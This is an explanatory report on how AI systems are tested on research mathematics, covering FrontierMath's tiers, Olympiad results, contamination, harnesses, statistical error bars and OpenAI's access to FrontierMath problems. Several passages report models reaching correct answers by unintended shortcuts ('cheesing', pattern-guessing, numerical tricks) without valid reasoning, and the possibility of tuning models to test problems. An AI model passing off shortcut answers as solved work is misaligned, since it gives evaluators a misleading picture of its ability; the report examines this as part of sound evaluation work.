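# Is AI progress in research mathematics outrunning the tests that measure it?

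## How AI is tested on mathematics and what saturation means

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a fixed scoring method, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text. Skuse explains in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that mathematics suits this kind of testing because it demands exact step-by-step reasoning and a computer can often check the result. Models kept reaching top scores on each new benchmark, so between 2019 and 2026 the problems went from school arithmetic to questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer. How much a score reveals depends on what the test asks for, how many tries the model gets and how many problems there are.

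### Answers and proofs

An answer-based test asks for a single object, such as a number or a formula, and a program checks it against the answer key. FrontierMath, a research-level benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, works this way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short piece of Python code that returns the answer, often an integer, and earns one point or none.

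Marking like this costs almost nothing, but nobody reads the reasoning. A model can spot a pattern in a few small cases, or let a computer try every possibility, and reach the correct number without an argument to support it. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to most existing tests. Test writers therefore prefer answers that are hard to guess. Blind guessing earns 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and practically nothing when the answer is a nine-digit integer. Educated guessing is harder to prevent. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of final-answer questions from new research papers, and the model presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. Some of its right answers may have been guesses too.

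A proof-based test requires the whole argument, which someone then has to read. In their 2025 trials, Balunovic and colleagues had two judges independently mark each anonymised proof against a scheme that allowed partial credit, a slow and expensive process.

Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, so no person has to grade the proof. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and supplies the step 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). If a step is missing, the check fails. A person still has to review whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because Lean doesn't check that. A verifier is a narrower program that tests whether a proposed object has a required property. If the task is to find two factors of a 300-digit number, the verifier multiplies the proposed factors and checks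 that the product matches, regardless of how the model found them.

The format of a test can greatly affect how well AI models score and which one does best. Dekoninck and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October 2026 final-answer questions and 35.8% on the September problems that required Lean proofs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored lower on the first set (79.8%) but higher on the second (47.2%). The two sets contain different problems, and writing Lean is partly a programming skill, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't show how much it guessed on the final-answer questions.

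### Private sets and contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a problem's solution, or most of it. A model trained on the published solutions to last year's contest may recall them instead of solving the problems. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest that developers had widely used to test models.

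One defence is to keep the test problems private. Epoch AI has released only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot then check the results and that the owner can grant access selectively. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Balunovic and colleagues instead use problems newer than the model being tested. Everything can then be public, but each test expires once models newer than its problems appear.

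Neither defence stops models from improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that keeping test data private did little to delay saturation. Only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence is thin, but the result is what one would expect, because secrecy stops models from memorising answers but not from working them out.

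### Attempts and harnesses

Models give different answers on different runs, so their scores depend on the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary single-run score, and pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It scored 13% each time, and its pass@2 was 17% because it solved eight different problems across the two runs.

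Pass@N uses the answer key to identify the successful attempt. An unsolved problem has no answer key, though a verifier or a Lean check can identify a successful attempt instead. In best-of-N, the model writes several solutions and chooses one itself. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution.

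Such arrangements are part of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, budget and instructions. Epoch AI's harness for FrontierMath lets the model run Python for up to 30 seconds at a time and ends the session at a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The effect of the harness on performance can be large or very small. For the 2025 Olympiad problems, the MathArena team had each model write 32 proofs per problem and judge them in a knockout tournament. This multiplied the work on each problem and, by the team's account, raised performance significantly. A year later, Dekoninck and colleagues found little overall difference between several coding harnesses, which mostly offered similar tools under different names.

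### Ceilings, floors and error bars

A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them or registers further progress. Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level observed. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. For example, a test on which the five best models all score 12% has stagnated, and a better model could make it useful again. Their index classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as saturated, but it measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so it can also count stagnant tests as saturated.

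A score near 100% shows that a model can do at least this kind of problem, but not how much more it can do. The score is still informative. In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argued that even a test saturated on its release day is worth having because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

A score near 0% sets an upper bound only for the conditions of the test, which include the harness as well as the model. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues tested publicly available models on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, and the models scored below 40%. But other researchers got full solutions to five of the six problems from one of those models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a more elaborate harness and no extra training. Their prompts included hints, such as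 a suggestion to try induction, according to a commenter in the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*.

A test's effective range is not always 0 to 100%. Errors in an answer key lower the score a perfect model would get, and some scoring rules let a program score well above 0 without doing any mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues run a test called BrokenArXiv, which gives models false statements to prove and rewards them for noticing that the statements are false. A program that declined every question would score 66.7%.

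Chance adds a further blur. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score, the typical distance between that score and the one it would get on the whole pool, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a range of 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% confidence interval. The private sets of FrontierMath make useful examples, with 41 problems in the hardest tier and 285 in the other three. At a score of 50% on 41 problems the formula gives √(0.25/41), about 0.078.

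| Score | Standard error, 41 problems | 95% interval | Standard error, 285 problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8 points | ±15.3 | 3.0 points | ±5.8 |
| 90% | 4.7 points | ±9.2 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 |

The error in the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. When both models score near 50%, their scores have to differ by about 22 points on 41 problems, or 8 points on 285, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Miller points out that the required gap is smaller when both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the required gaps fall to about 15 and 6 points.

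The formula gives an error of zero for a perfect score, even though a model that solves 41 out of 41 problems could still fail about 7% of similar ones. It also assumes that answers are independent. Balunovic and colleagues ask each question four times and count every answer separately, which Miller warns against because repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. For a score of 95% on the 30 questions of an AIME year, counting this way gives a standard error of 2 percentage points, but the true figure could be as high as 4.

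Leaderboards seldom take any of this into account. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for such calculations and re-analyses one public comparison of models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks in that comparison were not statistically significant.

### From word problems to research papers

Skuse describes a succession of early tests. Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset, released in 2019, contained over 100 million machine-generated school exercises. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. The same year, researchers at Berkeley released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A computer science PhD student scored around 40% on MATH, while the models of the day scored 5%.

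| Test | Year | Early AI score | Near the ceiling | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Dataset | 2019 | about 35% | over 90% in 2023 | about 4 years |
| GSM8K | 2021 | not given | 92% in 2023 (GPT-4) | about 2 years |
| MATH | 2021 | 5% | 94.8% in 2024 (o1) | about 3 years |
| AIME 2025 | 2025 | not given | 95.0% in 2025 (GPT-5) | under a year |

The AIME figure comes from Balunovic and colleagues, who put the top 1% of human entrants at 84.4%. Acceleration explains only part of the last column. The AIME also became a standard test when models were already good at contest problems, so scores on it had less room to rise than scores on MATH did.

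By 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues had retired every competition from their active test suite, citing saturation and contamination, and had moved to questions from new research papers. Models have improved quickly on these questions too. They estimate that the best model of May 2025 would score 17.6% on the current suite, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. BrokenArXiv was their hardest test when they introduced it in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra saturated that version, and in August they rebuilt the test around conjectures that recent papers had refuted. FrontierMath, which dates from late 2024, also tests research-level mathematics.

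### The Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of them. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the solutions 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

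In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think worked from the ordinary wording of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, within the time limit, and earned 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators, the contest's judges, graded its proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI also announced a score of 35, but Zira Daily reported that three former medallists had graded its proofs.

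Accounts differ on how official the 2025 grading was. Burnham describes Google's scripts as anonymous entries in the normal process. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, the coordinator remembers company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking for verdicts on the spot, without the usual consultation over marks. Both accounts may be accurate, for different companies. Google and OpenAI published their proofs, so the doubt is much more about the procedure than the mathematics. The IMO confirmed only that Google's answers were complete and correct, and did not examine the system that produced them.

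Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new about AI's mathematical ability. It uses difficulty ratings by the coach of the US team. The five problems that the systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, a range in which earlier models could already solve some problems occasionally. The sixth was rated 50, or "brutal". AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show where in that range the new systems' ability lay or whether they could match AlphaProof. The systems had become more reliable, however, producing five proofs without logical holes and with only one submission for each problem.

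In July 2026 the Chinese companies Xiaohongshu and Huawei announced that their models had scored 42 points out of 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that Xiaohongshu submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. An investor who tried the same problems on four other models reported full marks for all of them. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) says Xiaohongshu used the lightest model in its family. The scores of 28, 35 and 42 rise by one problem a year, but they aren't on a common scale because the problems change every summer, and no later model can score above 42.

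### What has to give

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Burnham writes that the classic reasoning test had four ingredients: the tasks were text only, they were easy to grade, they took an expert no more than several hours, and human experts still did them better than AI. He considers that combination obsolete and thinks a new test must give up at least one of the four. One option is to add images. When his colleagues photographed the parts of an IKEA kit and asked in which assembly step each part first appeared, top models got about 40%. A new test could also use much longer tasks, or include work that only people can judge, as the IMO did in 2025. Or it could pose problems that nobody has solved, which may still be easy to grade if a verifier exists.

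The later figures from Dekoninck and colleagues mostly support Burnham's argument. Their final-answer questions use the old format of short, text-only, automatically graded tasks at research level, and the best model already scores above 90%. Their Lean test is also text-only and fully automatic to grade, yet the best score is 47.2%. However, a proof that takes a mathematician a page can take far longer to write out in Lean, so the tasks are arguably no longer short.

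Using unsolved problems in a test also changes how they can be ranked. FrontierMath sorts its problems into tiers of difficulty, which run from undergraduate level to research mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The problem writers could judge difficulty because they knew the solutions. Nobody knows the solution to an open problem, and one that has resisted a few half-hearted attempts may turn out to be easy. Epoch AI therefore sorts its separate collection of open problems by how much mathematicians would care about a solution, from moderately interesting to a major breakthrough. A problem can be hard without being significant in this sense. No AI system that tried the last problem of the 2025 Olympiad solved it, but no mathematician's research depended on the answer.

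## FrontierMath's four difficulty tiers and how their scores rose

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH, but none of the six models Epoch tested scored above 2% on the new problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the hardest tier. Better models account for most of that rise, but Epoch also changed the test. The hardest tier stayed difficult for less time than the easier ones did.

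### Writing and rating the problems

Epoch developed FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Olympiad question writers and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days.

Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check: an integer, a matrix, or a formula in the algebra software SymPy. Requiring checkable answers made marking easy but excluded much of research mathematics, which mostly produces proofs.

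The writers created problems whose answers were large numbers or complicated objects, to keep the chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics below 1%. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity, difficulty and shortcuts. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 5% of problems, but Epoch reported errors in 42% after a full audit in 2026.

*LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, has described three ratings behind each problem's difficulty. "Background" is how much mathematics a solver must already know, from advanced high school to a research specialty. "Creativity" is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and "execution" is the number of hours needed to compute the answer after that. The tier label combines these three ratings into a single rank.

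The ratings estimate how difficult problems are for people. A model that has absorbed much of the mathematical literature starts with most of the background, and it can use a computer for much of the execution. Two problems that would each take a mathematician a week can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

The original 300 problems fall into three tiers. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), places Tier 1 near hard undergraduate and Olympiad problems and Tier 2 at advanced graduate level. Tier 3 problems resemble the exploratory questions a student meets early in a doctorate.

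Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 problems meant to represent research itself. Most of the writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a small project in their own field and condensed the result into one question. Epoch also held a two-day symposium where participants made their problems harder to solve with the methods AI models were using at the time. Judges gave a prize for the best problem, based partly on how long they expected AI models to fail to solve it. According to Research in Poland (2025), the participants thought that no single mathematician could solve all 50.

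Revising problems to make them harder for current models lowers the first scores on a test, but it doesn't necessarily make the mathematics deeper. Such a problem may be no harder than usual for a model with different weaknesses.

### From question to mark

In one of the sample problems that Besiroglu and colleagues made public, the solver must find a particular polynomial p of degree 19 and calculate p(19). Any polynomial p defines a curve of all pairs (x, y) for which p(x) = p(y). If p(x) = x², the curve consists of two straight lines, y = x and y = −x. For most polynomials of degree 19, it has only two pieces, the line y = x and one complicated remainder. The solver needs a polynomial whose curve has at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. Further conditions (real coefficients, only odd powers of x, a coefficient of 1 on x¹⁹ and of −19 on x) leave only one such polynomial.

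Someone who knows the Chebyshev polynomials, a classical family, may recognise that a rescaled member of the family fits. Its curve consists of one line and nine ellipses. Putting 19 into it gives

p(19) = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

Nobody would guess that number by luck. Proving that no other polynomial qualifies takes group theory, but a solver who skips the proof and submits the right integer still gets credit.

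Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* sets out how a model works through such a problem in the standard harness:

1. The model receives the question and the type of answer required, with advice to start from a plan and to check the result.
2. It reasons in text and runs Python whenever it likes, with libraries for algebra and number theory. Each run starts from scratch, so the model has to redefine anything it wants to reuse.
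3. Once the session has used 660,000 of its million tokens, the harness forces the model to submit an answer in its next message.
4. The model submits its Python function, which takes no input and has 30 seconds to return the result. A missing answer scores zero, as a wrong one does.

In November 2025 Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It then re-ran some recent strong models, but most older scores come from the smaller budget.

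### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The other large change came on 12 June 2026, when Epoch released version 2. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
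| Nov 2024 | best of six models | under 2% | – | first release | Epoch |
| Dec 2024 | o3, before release | over 25% | – | first release, 180 problems | OpenAI |
| Apr 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | – | v1 | Epoch |
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | – | v1 | Epoch |
| Jul 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6% | v1 | Epoch |
| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | v1 | Epoch |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | v1 | Epoch |
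| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | v1, larger budget | Epoch |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | v1, chat website | Epoch |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | v1 | Epoch |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | – | 48% | v1 | Google DeepMind |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0% | v2 | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 87.8% | v2 | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | v2 | OpenAI |

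The first Tier 4 scores were very low. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that o4-mini solved three of 48 problems (6.3%), while well-known models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 solved none.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared three expensive models on Tier 4 in what it called a "Battle Royale": GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy. None yet had an interface that a program could call, so Epoch typed the problems into the chat websites and graded the answers by hand. The models could search the web, which Epoch considered fair because the problems were unpublished and mathematicians look up papers too. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems and Deep Think five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the runs of GPT-5 Pro and its rivals, the models solved nine different problems, only one of which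 no model had solved before.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that its successor scored 38% two months later. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced a score of 48% for its AI co-mathematician, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

The version 2 figures in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so each model gets several runs at the test. On 41 problems, this could easily add one or two correct answers, each worth 2.4 points. 量子位 gives 90.2% for Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI gives 87.8%, a difference of one problem. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by four problems, which is within the range of chance if the two scores are treated as independent.

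On Tiers 1–3, sites that aggregate benchmark results put the best score at about 94% by October 2026.

### Two scores for o3

The biggest early jump in the table is also the most disputed. In December 2024, according to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen said that every model on the market scored below 2% and that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer questions, as opposed to training. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch measured its score at about 10%.

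Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that both the model and the test had changed. OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model, and its score came from 180 problems, while Epoch AI's came from 290. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may also have used a stronger harness or let the model compute for longer.

The difference in problem sets can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed all 110 additional problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The rest of the gap must come from the model version, the harness, the amount of computation or chance.

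OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, close to what Epoch later found, so the company had not hidden the weaker performance. But the headline figure of over 25% came from a setup that customers never got. Comparing it with "under 2%" set an unreleased model, run with an unusually large amount of compute, against ordinary runs of released models. Epoch measured a rise from under 2% in November to between 15 and 19% in April, achieved by the smaller o4-mini.

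### OpenAI's access to the problems

The o3 announcement also drew attention to who had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 original problems and had access to them. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not explain OpenAI's access to the problems. The agreement did not prevent Epoch from telling the problem writers that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

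Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems, and a commenter replied that Epoch should get it in writing. Epoch was still preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so nobody could have used it in December to check the 25% score.

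By March 2026 OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had the text and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems. Epoch had held back both the text and the solutions of the other 20, which let it compare how OpenAI's models did on the two groups. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in its two runs, and five of them were among the 20 held back.

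| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they would probably have scored higher in the left-hand column. On Tier 4 they scored lower there every time, and Epoch AI found no evidence in the GPT-5.2 Pro run of over-fitting, which means tuning a model to the particular problems on a test. On Tiers 1–3 the left-hand score was higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

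This reply assumes that the two groups of problems were equally hard, but a gap of about 30 points suggests that the 20 held-back Tier 4 problems were easier. If so, that difference could hide a modest advantage on the rest. The three Tier 4 rows also reuse the same problems with related models, so they aren't three separate tests. Testing a Google or Anthropic model on the same two groups would show whether the held-back problems are easier.

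The scores of OpenAI's competitors are better evidence, because Google and Anthropic came close to OpenAI's scores without its access to the problems. Google's Deep Think solved one problem fewer than GPT-5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of 41 on version 2.

### Whether the hardest tier lasted longest

At first, the tiers matched how hard the problems were for models. Around the time of the o3 announcement, Glazer found that about 40% of the problems models had solved came from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. According to *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, roughly a quarter of the benchmark was at the easiest, Olympiad-like level. On those figures, a Tier 1 problem was about twice as likely to be solved as a problem from the two tiers above it. Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, relied on heuristic shortcuts.

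How much scores fell on the harder tiers also depended on who ran the test. For o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, OpenAI reported 32% overall and 28% on Tier 3, only four points lower. Epoch got 11% overall from the same model, and when it ran o3-mini at medium effort, the model scored much higher on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

Every model that Epoch tested on both Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 did worse on Tier 4, but the difference shrank. Deep Think's success rate on Tiers 1–3 was nearly three times its rate on Tier 4. The ratio was two for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.3 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

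Scores on Tier 4, the "research-level" tier, trailed those on Tiers 1–3 by about half a year. The best score on Tiers 1–3 was at least 10% by April 2025, and Tier 4 reached that level six months later, in October. Tiers 1–3 reached 38% in November 2025, and Tier 4 did so four months later, in March 2026. All these figures predate the corrections, so the change of version doesn't explain the lag.

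Models saturated Tier 4, the hardest tier, faster than Tiers 1–3, measured from release. 量子位 dates Tier 4's release to 11 July 2025 and reported on 12 September 2026, 14 months later, that Epoch had declared it saturated. Tiers 1–3 came out in November 2024 and took just under two years, if the aggregators' 94% is right. Tier 4 came out when models were already improving fast, so it would have taken longer to saturate if Epoch had released it with the other tiers.

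Epoch's announcement counted every attempt by every model, a looser standard than a single score near 100%. By then, models had solved every problem at least once, with Astra solving the last unsolved one.

Some of the problem writers' comments help explain why models solved research-level problems as soon as they did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's writer, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, judged that the models' solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. In such cases, the model took an easier route than the one the writer had in mind, which the tier was based on.

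Pantone also wrote the last problem to be solved. He said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own. This is one case, but it suggests that by September 2026 the top model could solve a problem even when its writer had blocked the shortcuts.

### Why o3's score misled people about the Olympiad

When Balunovic and colleagues tested publicly available models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best scored below 40%. Glazer was among the experts who had expected o3 to win an easy IMO gold medal after OpenAI announced that it had scored 25% on FrontierMath. That expectation seemed reasonable because Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had looked at some of FrontierMath's research-level problems and said that they "appear to be at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems".

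The released models used less compute than the model that scored 25%, which explains part of the mistake, but the kind of difficulty explains more. An Olympiad problem needs little background, so teenagers can attempt it, but it requires a new idea and a written proof. Many FrontierMath problems require fewer new ideas but a great deal of background and a long calculation. The two kinds of problem score high on different ratings among Glazer's three, and a single tier number doesn't show this difference.

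Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 of o3-mini's raw reasoning records, supplied by OpenAI, on FrontierMath problems. All of them found the model extremely knowledgeable, and in about two thirds of the records they rated its ability to bring in relevant theorems at three out of five or better. But they found it lacking in creativity. One wrote that the model had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once those ran out. Another thought that AI might find an Olympiad problem for 13-year-olds harder than counting the points on a hyperelliptic curve over a large finite field, a task well beyond most undergraduates.

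Deep Think's results were similarly uneven in October 2025. It set a record on Tiers 1–3, but the public version earned only the equivalent of a bronze medal on the 2025 Olympiad and solved none of the problems that called for more creativity or intricate proofs, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

The experts overestimated o3, but AI reached the level they expected soon afterwards. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google met the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, seven months after the o3 announcement.

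### What a short answer leaves untested

Of the 29 o3-mini records that the mathematicians read, 13 ended in a correct answer. In a substantial minority of those 13, the model reached the answer without the intended reasoning, which Epoch calls "cheesing". In one case, it noticed a pattern, formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without attempting the proof that a mathematician would need to publish the result.

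*IMProofBench* (2025) tested models on both short answers and proofs for research-level problems. Grok 4 did best on the short-answer parts, getting 52% right, and GPT-5 did best on proofs, giving a fully correct solution to 22% of the problems. The 30-point gap is only a rough guide to what marking only the answers misses, because it compares two different models and a short-answer part may be easier than the full problem.

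A question can be designed so that an unproved assumption leads to a wrong answer. One Tier 4 writer thought that models kept failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had met the same question in his own research, and only saw that the truth was subtler when he attempted the proof. A short answer can test rigour in this way only when the plausible assumption is false, because otherwise careful and careless solvers submit the same number.

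Reading a solution can reveal weaknesses that its score does not. Number theorist Ken Ono gave a generally favourable review of a GPT-5.2 solution to his Tier 4 problem, but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. The solution received one point, the same as a flawless argument would have.

FrontierMath also leaves out parts of research that the problem's writer has already done, such as deciding that a question is worth asking and finding a version with a definite answer. Researchers often don't know whether a solution exists or what form it would take, but every FrontierMath problem has a solution, and its rough form is clear from the start. Because the writer must already know the answer, no problem can require a theory that nobody has yet developed. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, Hass chose the next question by suggesting a more challenging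 formulation, which the model also solved.

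## Repeated runs and an error audit of FrontierMath

FrontierMath had almost no headroom left by the time GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4. Headroom is the part of a benchmark that no system has solved yet but that some system could. Epoch AI had tried to estimate it for Tiers 1–3 a year earlier. In October 2025, Burnham ran one model repeatedly, pooled the results with all other recorded runs, and concluded that models at the time could solve less than 70% of the problems. Eight months later, Epoch finished an audit that found errors in 42% of the benchmark. Many of the problems that had seemed too hard for the models may have contained errors.

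### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

When Burnham wrote Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the best score from a single run on Tiers 1–3 was 29%. He wanted to know how many problems a model could solve at least once in repeated attempts, because a model that finds the right idea once in 30 attempts may have a successor that finds it every time. Lucky guesses would add little to this count, since a blind guess at a FrontierMath answer is almost never right. Earlier experiments had suggested that pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, grows in proportion to log(N), so each doubling of the attempts adds the same number of points. If that trend had continued without limit, enough attempts would have saturated FrontierMath.

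Burnham gave GPT-5 32 attempts at each of the 290 private problems, with ten times the usual token budget. He had meant to use the model's high reasoning setting, but a software bug set it to medium. He also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a system that could search the web. OpenAI had carried out those runs, and Epoch had graded them.

| Attempts per problem | GPT-5: solved at least once | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent: solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
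|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | – | 80 (27%) | – |
| 2 | 101 (35%) | 5.4 points | 99 (34%) | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 4.5 | 117 (40%) | 5.9 |
| 8 | 123 (43%) | 3.3 | 130 (45%) | 4.8 |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 2.1 | 142 (49%) | 4.0 |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | 1.5 | – | – |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. Burnham therefore expected GPT-5 to gain another half a point at 64 attempts and nothing after that. This puts the cap at about 47%, which he rounded to "below 50%". The cap changes little if the gains instead shrink by a constant proportion. A 27% reduction per doubling fits the same figures, leaves four more points to gain and puts the cap at 50%. Burnham acknowledged that a function with no limit could look the same over this range if it grew slowly enough.

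As a check, he drew ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. This rules out a large number of problems that only needed more attempts, but ten is a small sample. Even if GPT-5 could have solved a quarter of the 125 with 100 more attempts at each, a random sample of ten would have missed all of those about one time in twenty.

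Failing a problem 132 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve it. Burnham gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve the whole problem once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, and an experimenter would need 709 attempts for an even chance of seeing a solution. Burnham would still want to call such a problem within reach. A model can also solve a problem on every attempt and never get credit if the stored answer is wrong.

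### Every run on file

Epoch's 127 runs consisted of the GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent runs, 52 from its public results pages, 20 of o4-mini, one of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and six miscellaneous experiments. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once, a measure Burnham called "pass@the-kitchen-sink".

Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one that no other group did. Burnham took this to mean that models from different developers were good at much the same problems. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, solving 14 problems that no other group did. He attributed this to web search, since some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result.

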